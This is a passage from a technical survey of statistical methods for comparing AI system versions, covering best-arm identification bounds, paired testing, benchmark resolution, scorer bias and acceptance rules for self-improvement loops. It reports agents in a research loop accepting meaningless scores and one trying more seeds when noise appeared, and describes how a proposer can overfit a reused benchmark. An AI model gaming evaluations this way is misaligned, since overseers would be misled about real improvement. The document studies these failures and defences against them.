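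*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends Sequential Halving to versions whose scores differ in how noisy they are. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) shows that Sequential Halving also works well for finding a version within ε of the best, even though the algorithm does not use ε.

A system that generates candidates easily may have more of them than it can run even once, so it may miss the best one by never trying it. *Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) treats this as a separate source of error from noisy scores. Its method compares candidates three at a time, gives the best one more runs, discards the worst, and holds the middle one for comparison with others. Counting held candidates that later advance, the share promoted from each level is 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or one half, as in Sequential Halving. The method doesn't require knowing the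 total number of runs in advance, so it suits a team that may have to stop at any time.

### The cost of not knowing how hard the problem is

Both elimination methods guarantee an error probability of at most e^(−T/(H log K)), up to constants, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the rivals. In the fixed-confidence setting, the number of runs needed for very small δ is proportional to H ln(1/δ). Many researchers therefore expected that some fixed-budget method would reach e^(−T/H), without the log K factor.

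Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no method can do this on every problem. For any method, there is at least one problem on which the error probability is at least

(1/6) × e^(−400T/(H log K)).

The proof uses K possible worlds, with a different version best in each. In world i, version i's success rate is above 50% by the same amount that it is below 50% in the other worlds, and nothing else changes. The tester may even know the full list of worlds and only has to find out which one is real. To reach an error probability of e^(−T/H) in world i, the method must give version i a certain number of runs, even when its early results look poor. The worlds differ in difficulty, and the proof sets the distances from 50% so that these required runs add up to about log K times the T available runs, which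 means at least one version must get too few.

The extra factor arises because the tester doesn't know H. Audibert and colleagues had already described UCB-E, a method that avoids this factor if the tester supplies a good estimate of H. They didn't think estimating H during the test would work in general, because an unlucky start can make the method stop running the best version. By the time a fixed-budget tester discovers that a problem is harder than it looked, the runs may already have been used on the wrong versions, whereas a fixed-confidence tester can keep sampling.

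The lower bound has little numerical value for AI evaluation because its constant of 400 is very loose and the theorem applies only to enormous budgets. For ten rivals each one point behind the best, H is 100,000 and the theorem requires about 260 million runs. The bound matters mainly for theory, since it shows that, apart from constants, no method can improve on the guarantee of Successive Rejects for every problem at once.

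### Whether there is one best error rate

In the fixed-confidence setting, Track-and-Stop attains the limit set by the characteristic time T\* on every problem as δ approaches zero. Researchers say a setting "admits a complexity" when such a limit exists and a single method attains it on every problem.

Qin (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether the fixed-budget setting has a complexity, a question first presented at a learning-theory conference in 2022. Qin also asked whether any other method always does at least as well as splitting the runs evenly. Wang and colleagues answered this second question for two versions with pass/fail scores. The two natural guesses for the complexity were the fixed-confidence value and the rate of the static oracle, an imaginary tester who knows all the scores and chooses the best fixed shares of the runs. Both guesses are right for two versions with Gaussian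 scores and known variances, because the ideal shares then depend only on the variances. Earlier work had shown that both fail for pass/fail scores when there are many versions.

Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, made the question precise with a difficulty ratio, which equals two on a problem where a method's error falls half as fast as the static oracle's. Degenne proved that if best-arm identification has a complexity, it must be the static oracle's rate. A complexity therefore exists only if a single method keeps the ratio at or below one on every problem.

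No method does so for two versions with pass/fail scores, although even splitting loses little at the rates considered here, such as the 3% in the sandbox example. With K versions and Gaussian scores, every method has a ratio of at least (3/80) ln K on some problem. This bound exceeds one only when K is above about 380 billion, so it left the question unresolved for any realistic number of Gaussian versions above two.

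Goldberger settled the question in July 2026 by proving that, for three or more versions, no complexity exists for any one-parameter natural exponential family, a class that includes pass/fail scores and Gaussian scores with known variance. The proof adds up the shares of the runs that a method would need. In its baseline world, version 1 leads version 2 slightly and the others are much further behind, each at a vastly greater distance than the one before. The proof also uses several other worlds. In one, version 2 is better than version 1, and in each of the rest, one of the trailing versions is the best.

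In all these worlds, the method can make a mistake if the results happen to resemble the baseline. Only runs of the versions whose scores differ from the baseline make this less likely. To match the static oracle in the first world, the method must give all its runs to versions 1 and 2 whenever the results look like the baseline. To match it in the world where version j is best, it must give version j a share of at least

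1/(1 + √(j − 1))².

The denominator is the same expression that appeared in the number of runs needed, at fixed confidence, to separate one best version from j − 1 equal rivals. With three versions, the third needs a share of 17%, so the required shares total 117%. For any method, there is therefore some world in which its error falls at most 1/1.17, or 85%, as fast as the oracle's. This limit is 54% with 11 versions and 29% with 101.

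The worlds in the proof have extreme differences between their gaps, and the result concerns the limit of large budgets, so it doesn't imply that a typical set of candidates is this unfavourable. It does rule out a fixed-budget counterpart to T\*, a single formula that gives the attainable error rate for every set of three or more versions. The best method depends on which problems the tester expects to meet. Goldberger suggests either seeking the best worst-case guarantee or looking for methods that no rival beats on every problem. The known methods that achieve the best worst-case guarantee take too much computation to use.

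### Turning a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one

Five months earlier, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) had reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. Their paper, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, showed how to convert fixed-confidence methods into fixed-budget ones with nearly the same sample complexity.

A tester who knew how many runs a fixed-confidence method needs at each error level δ could easily adapt it to a fixed budget of T runs. They would run the method at the smallest δ for which T runs are enough, accept its answer if it stopped in time, and otherwise name any version. The method stops with a wrong answer with probability at most δ and runs out of budget with probability at most δ, so the total chance of error is at most 2δ.

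The number of runs a fixed-confidence method needs depends on the unknown gaps, so the conversion procedure, FC2FB, tries many error levels. With 11 versions and 2.2 million runs, the recommended settings give 17 stages of about 129,000 runs each. The first stage uses the strictest error level, δ = 2^(−65,536). Each later stage takes the square root of the previous level, so the second uses 2^(−32,768) and the last uses 1/2. If the fixed-confidence method doesn't stop within a stage, FC2FB abandons that attempt and starts the next stage, accepting the first answer it gets. The answer is very reliable when the problem is easy enough to finish in an early stage, and becomes less reliable as harder problems take more stages.

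If the original method needs about A ln(1/δ) runs, the converted one needs about A ln(A/δ) × ln ln(1/δ), up to constants. The conversion also works for more structured problems, such as those where each version's score depends on a few known features. For several of these problems, it improves on earlier fixed-budget guarantees.

The two 2026 results are compatible because they measure performance with different precision. Goldberger's theorem concerns the exact rate at which the error falls, so even a 15% shortfall rules out a complexity. The conversion theorem ignores logarithmic factors, which can be large. In the example with 2.2 million runs, the guaranteed rate for FC2FB may be about 70 times lower than the rate implied by the fixed-confidence method. That gap leaves ample room for the loss by a factor of at least 1.86 that Goldberger's theorem requires for 11 versions, and for the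 extra log K that Carpentier and Locatelli found. Balagopalan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't establish a fixed-budget method with the best possible rate on every problem.

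## Getting more information from each evaluation run

The bounds so far assume that runs are independent and that each uses a newly chosen task. Part of the noise in the comparison then comes from one version happening to get easier tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the difficulty of the tasks affects both scores equally and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Running both versions on the same tasks

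Suppose the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same 1,000 tasks, with these results:

| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 455 | 55 |
| Candidate fails | 45 | 445 |

The candidate solves 51% of the tasks and the incumbent 50%, as in the earlier examples. They get different outcomes on 100 of the 1,000 tasks, so the discordance rate d is 10%.

To find the noise in this comparison, give each task a score of +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap Δ. Their squares are 1 on the discordant tasks and 0 on the rest, so the average square is d, and the variance is

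d − Δ².

In this example, the per-task difference between the two versions' scores has a variance of 0.0999 with pairing, where both versions run the same tasks. If each version ran separate tasks, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two versions' variances, about 0.5. Over 1,000 tasks, the candidate's lead therefore has a standard deviation of 10 tasks with pairing and 22 without it.

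Researchers who compare models usually plan for a two-sided 5% significance test with 80% power. Such a test declares a difference when the lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and a true gap passes that threshold 80% of the time if it is 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. For n shared tasks, the smallest detectable gap is therefore about

2.8 × √(d/n),

and the number of tasks needed to detect a gap Δ is 7.84 × (d − Δ²)/Δ². For a one-point gap with d at 10%, this gives about 7,800 shared tasks, or 15,700 runs. Without pairing, the same test takes 78,400 runs. That is more than the 42,400-run minimum because it is the full size of an ordinary test, not a lower bound on an average.

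The minimum number of runs also falls by the same factor of five. The change-of-measure argument gives a minimum of about 8,500 runs at δ = 0.05 for any δ-correct procedure that runs both versions on every task.

Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed because it makes the decisive pairs, those in which exactly one version succeeds, more informative. With separate tasks, about half of all pairs are decisive and the candidate wins 51% of them, whereas with shared tasks only 10% are decisive but the candidate wins 55%. Each decisive pair then provides 25 times as much evidence but occurs a fifth as often. In the earlier betting test, staking 10% on each decisive pair would reach $20 after about 12,000 runs on average, compared with 60,000 for separate tasks. McNemar's test, published in 1947 and now the standard fixed-size test for paired pass/fail results,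 also uses only the decisive pairs.

### How often two versions disagree

The discordance rate depends on how similar the versions are. If their success rates are close and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes on the same task, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a median reduction factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons among five open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

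Versions of a single model usually agree more. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median discordance rate of 12%. The median ranged across benchmarks from 3.4% on multistep reasoning puzzles to 14% on MMLU. The rate was only 4.8% on GPQA, even though its graduate-level science questions are harder than MMLU's, so difficulty did not determine the rate. The share of questions on which the two models differed was typically about five times the difference in their scores. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

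A candidate that differs from the incumbent by one small edit is probably more like these compressed models than like an unrelated model. But an AI agent's output often varies from run to run, so even two copies of the same agent will disagree on some tasks, which limits how far d can fall.

The number of questions needed to tell two models apart can depend more on their discordance than on the gap between their scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the second- and third-ranked models in Kotawala's data are 1.73 points apart, and the fifth and sixth are 1.88 points apart. Detecting a gap of the observed size takes 778 questions for the first pair and 5,786 for the second, because the fifth and sixth models disagree far more often.

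A comparison needs the fewest tasks when the candidate never fails a task the incumbent solves. For example, if a change fixes a crash that affects 1% of tasks and alters nothing else, then d equals Δ and every decisive task is a win for the candidate. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would win the first five decisive tasks with probability 1 in 32. Observing five wins takes about 500 tasks on average. A fixed-size two-sided test needs six wins without a loss, and about 790 tasks for an 80% chance of seeing them.

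The number of tasks now grows in proportion to 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². If the crash affected one task in 1,000, five wins would take about 5,000 tasks, whereas an improvement of the same size with d at 10% would take 784,000. But five wins and one loss are too weak as evidence for a 5% test, and random variation in the output can cause a loss even when the change does no harm.

### What existing benchmarks can resolve

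When d is 10%, a benchmark of 500 tasks can detect a gap of about 4 points. Detecting a 2-point gap takes 2,000 tasks. Benchmarks for AI agents are often much smaller because each task can involve many model calls.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used results from the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard to calculate the smallest gaps between agents that seven benchmarks can detect. Their main example is a small version of SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software defects. It has 48 tasks shared by all 34 runs they compared. Even if the better agent solves every task that the other solves, it must solve six more for an exact test to reach significance, so the observed gap must be at least 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. In practice, the better agent also fails some tasks that the other solves. In simulations based on the observed disagreements between agents,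 the true gap had to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detection.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest observed gap that can be significant | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SWE-bench (small version) | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
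| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

By the formula above, 20.7 points on 48 tasks corresponds to disagreement on roughly 30% of tasks, which is typical of agents built from different models and software. The 20.7 points would be lower for a candidate more similar to its incumbent, but never below the 12.5-point floor. On AssistantBench, the agents' scores span 15.2 points, which is less than that benchmark's floor, so it cannot separate any two of them at the 5% level.

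The top SWE-bench run cost $170.78 and solved seven more of the 48 tasks than a run costing $34.16. Srinivasan and Menzies could not distinguish the two runs with so few tasks after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Larger benchmarks also leave close rankings unsettled. Kotawala found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions. In 40 comparisons of smaller models, all gaps above 5 points were resolved, but none of 2 points or less were. On MMLU-Pro, an anytime-valid test, which lets the tester keep checking the results, would need 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-size test. Some benchmark designers now publish this limit. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) report in *PolyRoute* that their 322 multilingual support messages can't resolve differences below about 4 points among the best systems.

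*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested methods that use earlier models' results to select a small subset of a benchmark. The standard was easier to meet than a significance test, since the subset only had to rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. For models 2 points apart, ten questions gave the right order at most 65% of the time, while 500 random questions gave it more than 90% of the time. Careful selection helped with very small subsets, but random sampling was competitive by about 250 questions.

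### Why repeating the same tasks has a limit

If a team has only 48 tasks, running each one many times reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not the noise from the choice of tasks.

Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the two versions' success probabilities on task i. The difference pᵢ − qᵢ varies from task to task, because a change usually helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Call the variance of this difference τ². Even on a single task the outcomes vary from run to run. Averaged over tasks, this second variance is

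ω² = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

If the tester runs each version k times on each of n tasks, the variance of the measured gap is

(τ² + ω²/k)/n.

More repeats shrink the second term only. With k = 1 the numerator is the paired variance d − Δ² from before.

Suppose d is 10% and the two kinds of noise contribute about half each. On 500 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is 4.0 points with one run of each version per task. Ten runs of each version per task, or 10,000 runs in total, reduce it to 2.9 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.8. If the team instead used the 10,000 runs to test each version once on 5,000 different tasks, it could detect a gap of 1.25 points. For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are always at least as useful as repeats, so repeats make sense mainly when good tasks are scarce or expensive to write.

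The limit applies to conclusions about tasks outside the test. If the 48 tasks were the only work the system would ever do, choosing them would add no noise, and enough repeats would reveal the true gap. Developers of a self-improving system usually care about tasks it hasn't seen yet.

Related tasks have a similar effect to repeated ones. If a benchmark's tasks fall into groups and a version's advantage is concentrated in a few groups, each further task from the same group adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of tasks by

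1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the average group size and r is the correlation of the paired differences within a group. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each, so even a tiny correlation matters. The models ranked fourth and fifth are 6.6 points apart, and Kotawala calculates that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect such a gap. The lead varies so much between subjects, with r at 0.036, that the corrected number is 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Correcting all nine neighbouring pairs raises the number of unresolved ones from four to six.

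This correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range. A team that cares only about those 14 can use the smaller number. For coding agents, the natural groups are repositories, and a candidate that does well on several issues from one repository may be suited only to that repository.

### When one observation is a whole training run

If the change is to a training recipe, the random seed also adds noise, because it sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, as in the earlier training example, the difference in score between one model from each recipe has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even when the recipes are equally good. Testing the two models on more tasks does not reduce this seed noise.

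Singh measured this kind of noise in model compression. Two common compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh paired the comparison by giving both methods the same text samples, and repeated it with five seeds for drawing the sample. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the seed could change which method scored higher. In seven of the eight, the range across seeds was at least as large as the gap between the methods. Pairing removes the noise that both methods share, but a single seed still gives only one observation of the difference between them.

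Competitions in efficient training have had to write rules about this. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes one such competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight H100 processors. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Records now fall by small amounts. In May 2026, djdumpling and two classmates submitted a time of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, after dozens of failed experiments. Their change to the model's attention layers let them cut 30 steps from the training schedule.

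A participant could break a training-speed record by cutting slightly too many steps and submitting a lucky run that still reached a loss of 3.28. The *modded nanogpt* rules, as of early 2025, therefore require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is no more than 3.28. Testing one recipe against a fixed number takes fewer runs than comparing two recipes whose losses are both uncertain.

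The number of runs needed depends on how far the recipe's average loss is below the target. Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.0015. A recipe that averages 0.002 below the target would need seven runs to pass, and one that averages 0.001 below would need 16. Sixteen 81-second runs on eight processors use less than three processor-hours.

The measurement conditions also have to match. When the organisers changed their timing rules in early 2025, they re-timed the existing record at 2.997 minutes instead of 2.933. The same recipe's time rose by nearly four seconds, more than six times the improvement that djdumpling reported.

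OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest also sets a minimum improvement. Its *record submissions* page requires a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats of loss and to have evidence at p < 0.01 from several runs. The minimum stops participants from using many runs to establish trivial gains.

Automated researchers face the same noise. In a separate track of the speedrun, participants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and aim to reach the target loss in the fewest steps. According to the AI company Prime Intellect, results there must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", which means trying seeds until one gives a good result. The company let 18 frontier models work on this track in 153 autonomous runs. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best validated results were 2,726 steps for Claude Fable 5, 2,920 for Claude Opus 5 and 2,930 for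 Kimi K3.

Many research loops have no such rule. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch loop, a coding agent edits a small training program, trains a model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation loss is lower than the best so far. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, built a similar loop with five-minute training runs. Saponati compared three agents by repeating the whole loop ten times with each, since a single loop can go well or badly by chance. Two agents made more progress than random changes to the settings, and the third made less.

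Saponati then replaced the validation score with a random number, unrelated to the model, that varied around a fixed value with a standard deviation of 0.02. The agents accepted every result at face value, and none detected that the score was meaningless. GPT-5.5 noticed that the score seemed sensitive to chance and responded by trying different seeds much more often.

Each loop had time for about 50 training runs. Among 50 such random scores, the lowest is on average 0.045 below the fixed value, and a rule that keeps every new best result accepts three or four useless edits in reaching it. Retraining each promising edit with a few new seeds would identify most of these, but would leave time to try fewer edits.

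### Finer scores and cheap predictions

Pass/fail scoring gives a near miss and a complete failure the same score. If a task has ten parts and the score is the share completed, two versions may differ by a tenth of a point on many tasks instead of by a full point on a few. The sample-size formula still holds with the variance of these differences in place of d − Δ². If partial credit reduces the standard deviation of the paired difference from 0.32 to 0.2 and leaves the average gap unchanged, the tester needs about 60% fewer tasks.

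SciCode and CORE-Bench, two of the benchmarks in the table, include scores for parts of tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies counted only complete successes, and on SciCode no two of the 38 runs were distinguishable after correction. The partial scores might have distinguished some of those runs.

Loss is an even finer measure because it averages over the prediction of every token in the validation text. The choice of text therefore adds little noise, and most of the remaining noise comes from the training seed. This is why the speedrun can work with loss differences of a few thousandths. But a lower loss does not guarantee that a model will solve more tasks, so a team that switches to loss gains precision but measures something slightly different from task performance.

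Predicting scores can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, in which most cells are still empty. Models tend to have similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses, so a simple statistical model can predict the missing scores from the known ones. These predictions require almost no computation, but they can be systematically wrong.

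Their method, PULSE, corrects the predictions using real runs. In simplified form, it estimates a model's score as

the average prediction over all questions + the average of (actual − predicted) over the questions it has run.

If the predictions are too high, the second term subtracts the excess on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. If the predictions are good, the second term measures only small errors. With the best weighting of the predictions, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times what it would be without them, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of runs needed by a quarter, and one of 0.7 reduces it by about half. PULSE also gives less weight to predictions that turn out to be uninformative.

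Tolochinsky and colleagues tested this on sets of 1,000 models in which the best model led the second by one to three points. They used UCB-E, the fixed-budget method described earlier, to choose which model to run next. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E alone. A version that treated the predictions as real scores, without the correction, did worse than using no predictions.

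The predictor had learned about the questions from the results of more than 2,000 older models. A team with a private set of tasks and a dozen past versions has less to learn from, so it should expect a smaller saving. But it also has the incumbent's results, which are a good prediction of the candidate's. If the incumbent has already attempted all the tasks, only the candidate has to run, and the paired test for a one-point gap takes 7,800 new runs instead of 15,700. Reusing those tasks for one candidate after another risks overfitting to them.

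### When the scorer is wrong

All these methods reduce random error, but they don't correct a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. Singh gives an example in which a program extracts the final answer from a model's written solution to a mathematics problem. Changing the extraction rule raised one model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. If a candidate formats its answers differently from the incumbent, a rule like this can create or hide a large gap between their scores.

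In *PAC-CF*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) work out how much such errors limit a comparison. They study AI systems that search for a solution by having a language model score possible next steps and dropping the low-scoring ones, but their mathematics applies to any two options. They assume the scorer's average score for each option may be wrong by up to L in either direction.

Suppose L is one point, and the true scores are 51% for the candidate and 49% for the incumbent. If the scorer underrates the candidate by a point and overrates the incumbent by a point, both appear to score 50%. The same would happen if the true scores and the errors were swapped, making the incumbent the better version. More runs can't distinguish these two cases, so no procedure can be right 95% of the time in both. Identifying the better version can therefore be impossible when the true gap is no larger than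 2L.

For larger gaps the two-world argument works as before, but with only the part of the gap that the scorer's errors can't hide. For Gaussian scores with variance σ², Qian and colleagues prove that a procedure with error level δ needs, in the worst case, at least

2σ² × KL(1 − δ, δ)/(Δ − 2L)²

runs on average. With a true gap of five points and L at one point, the bias raises this minimum by a factor of (5/3)², or 2.8. At a gap of 2.5 points the factor is 25.

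Being certain of the answer takes a larger gap. If one version appears to lead by two points, the whole lead could be due to the scorer, so the tester has to see a lead of more than 2L. But the scorer's errors may also make a true gap look 2L smaller than it is. Only a true gap above 4L is therefore sure to produce a convincing lead. Qian and colleagues prove that their elimination rule then works with a number of scorings roughly proportional to

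σ²/(Δ − 4L)²,

apart from logarithmic factors and any tolerance ε. When the gap is between 2L and 4L, enough runs will put the versions in the right order, but their rule may never be able to confirm it.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which scoring errors raise one version's score and lower the other's. Errors that affect both versions equally cancel out of the difference, just as the difficulty of shared tasks does. A strict grader that rejects 5% of correct answers from each version therefore has little effect on the comparison. Errors distort the comparison when they depend on the version, for instance if the candidate writes longer answers and the grader scores longer answers higher.

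An experiment by Qian and colleagues shows how persistent these errors can be. They asked a language model with 14 billion parameters to score possible next cities in a route-planning problem for which they had computed the shortest tour. They looked at points where the model had eight cities to choose from and the best one was not the nearest. Keeping the four highest-scoring cities discarded the best one 57.5% of the time when the model scored each city once, and 64.4% of the time when they averaged 16 scores for each city. Keeping four cities at random would have discarded it half the time.

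The tester needs some results from a source that is right on average, such as expert graders or a reliable automatic check, because more scoring of the same kind could not have solved this problem. Qian and colleagues use verified outcomes from 60 tasks to learn how far a good option's score tends to fall below the leader's, then drop only options that fall further behind.

To measure a small gap, the tester can instead use the correction from PULSE, with the biased scorer supplying the predictions and the trusted scorer supplying the actual scores. Suppose the biased scorer can grade both versions on a very large number of tasks, and the two scorers differ on which version did better in 5% of them. Detecting a one-point gap then requires trusted grades for both versions on about 3,900 tasks. When d is 10%, this is half as many as the tester would need without the biased scorer.

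## Accepting changes again and again on the same benchmark

A self-improving system has to decide many times whether to replace its incumbent, and it usually runs every candidate on the same tasks. A test that is reliable for a single decision can then go wrong for three reasons.

One reason is that the system picks the luckiest of several candidates. Suppose it proposes eight, all as good as the incumbent, and runs them on 1,000 tasks with a discordance rate of 10%. Each candidate's measured lead over the incumbent has a standard deviation of one point. If the leads vary independently, the largest of the eight averages 1.4 points.

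Errors also accumulate over many tests. If the system tests one useless candidate in each of 200 rounds at the 5% level, it promotes about ten of them, and the chance that it promotes none is below one in 25,000.

These two errors would occur even if every round used new tasks, and the Bonferroni correction deals with both by dividing the error level by the number of tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, each test has an error level of 5%/1,600, or about 0.003%. This keeps the chance of any false promotion to at most 5%, and raises the required lead only from 1.6 to 4.0 standard deviations.

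The third error comes from feedback. The proposer, the part of the system that suggests changes, uses the results of earlier candidates to design new ones. Later candidates may therefore suit the benchmark's tasks without being better in general. The Bonferroni correction does not prevent this.

### How a useless version passes a corrected test

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a proposer submits 100 versions that each answer by an arbitrary rule, so their true success rate is 50%. Their scores are close to 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 16. The proposer reverses every answer of the versions that scored below 500, so all 100 now score above 500, by about 13 on average. It then builds a new version that answers each question by majority vote of the 100.

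The small leads add up, and the new version gets about 600 questions right. On new questions it would still be right half the time. It is the 101st version tested, and its score passes a Bonferroni correction for 101 tests, which requires about 552 correct answers. It would pass even a correction for a million tests, which requires about 584.

The correction fails because it assumes that someone chose all 101 versions before seeing any scores. The last version depends on which of the first 100 scored above 500, so it could have been any of 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Among so many useless versions, some will score 600 by luck, and the earlier scores led the proposer to one of them. Dividing the error level by 2¹⁰⁰ would raise the required score to about 690, so the last version would fail with its score of 600.

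*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the general rate for this attack, which is due to Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt. A proposer who has seen the scores of i − 1 earlier versions on N tasks can inflate the next score by an amount proportional to √(i/N). Without feedback, the inflation is much smaller, and the luckiest of 100 arbitrary versions would score about 540. A proposer can get part of this effect without intending an attack, because keeping and combining the edits that raised the score is a normal way to work.

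### Telling the proposer less

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) founded the study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They observed that data analysis is adaptive by nature because analysts choose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results on the same data. One remedy is to limit how much each result reveals about the data.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set. The analyst asks for an average, and the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the holdout data. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. When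 the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar defence for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the same team's previous best, so small random gains give the team no feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the leaderboard's error below ε takes a number of test examples proportional to M/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times when estimating a single score in the ordinary way.

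Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduced the feedback to one bit, so the proposer learns only whether its latest model beats the best so far. This lets us count every sequence of feedback the proposer could have received. Suppose it may submit 50 models and the run stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible sequences. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the seventh improvement's score is within 4.7 points of its true value, however cleverly the proposer used the feedback. For the first model, the margin is 2.4 points. The margin only doubles because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible sequences.

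### An error limit for each candidate

Three recent rules for accepting changes in a self-improvement loop control errors to different degrees. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tests each candidate separately. The Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu and colleagues, first posted in October 2025) limits errors over the whole run, but each test needs new data. REUSE, introduced in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), also limits errors over the whole run but keeps the same tasks.

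| Rule | Guarantee at the 5% level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | A candidate that is not better has at most a 5% chance of promotion | The candidate was not adapted to the test tasks |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The whole run has at most a 5% chance of containing a false promotion | Each test draws new data after the candidate is frozen |
| REUSE | The whole run has at most a 5% chance of containing a false promotion | The proposer learns nothing about the test tasks except which candidates passed |

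PACE runs both versions on the same tasks and compares them with the anytime-valid betting test described earlier. It stakes half its wealth on the candidate at each decisive task and promotes the candidate if the wealth grows twentyfold, so eight wins in a row are enough.

A stake this large suits only big improvements, because the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the decisive tasks. With a discordance rate of 10%, a candidate that is one point better wins 55% of them, and PACE would promote it at most 16% of the time, however many tasks were available. A smaller stake would detect more of these small improvements but take longer to confirm large ones.

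The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, not to a whole run. If a loop tests 200 useless candidates, the 5% limit on each allows ten false promotions on average. The guarantee also assumes that a useless candidate wins at most half of the decisive tasks, which stops being true once the proposer has adapted to those tasks. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reusing the benchmark as an empirical question.

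ZayxShawn examined this using agents built on small language models from 2024, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's prompt, and the loop tested the edit on the same 40 school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn then tested every promoted edit on 120 other problems and counted the promotion as false if accuracy on those problems did not rise.

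In a controlled setting, the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. The usual rule of keeping any candidate with a higher score led to three or more promotions per run on average. Of these, 42% were false with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion one. PACE made one promotion in each of its five runs per model, and it was always the real improvement. With the smaller model, both rules ended with a gain of 57 points. With the larger one, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4 between runs, while the higher-score rule gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30, because it sometimes accepted a very harmful edit. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

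The improvement in this experiment was unusually easy to confirm, and a fixed-size paired test did just as well as PACE. If each of the 40 problems counts once, PACE can only promote a candidate that is at least eight problems ahead, an observed gain of 20 points. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, removing it raised the score by about 18 points. PACE then gained 14 points on average. The higher-score rule gained the full 18, but 17% of its promotions were false.

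ZayxShawn also tried a setting where no large improvement was available and answers varied from run to run. The higher-score rule promoted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. Over three runs per model, PACE promoted one edit with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions.

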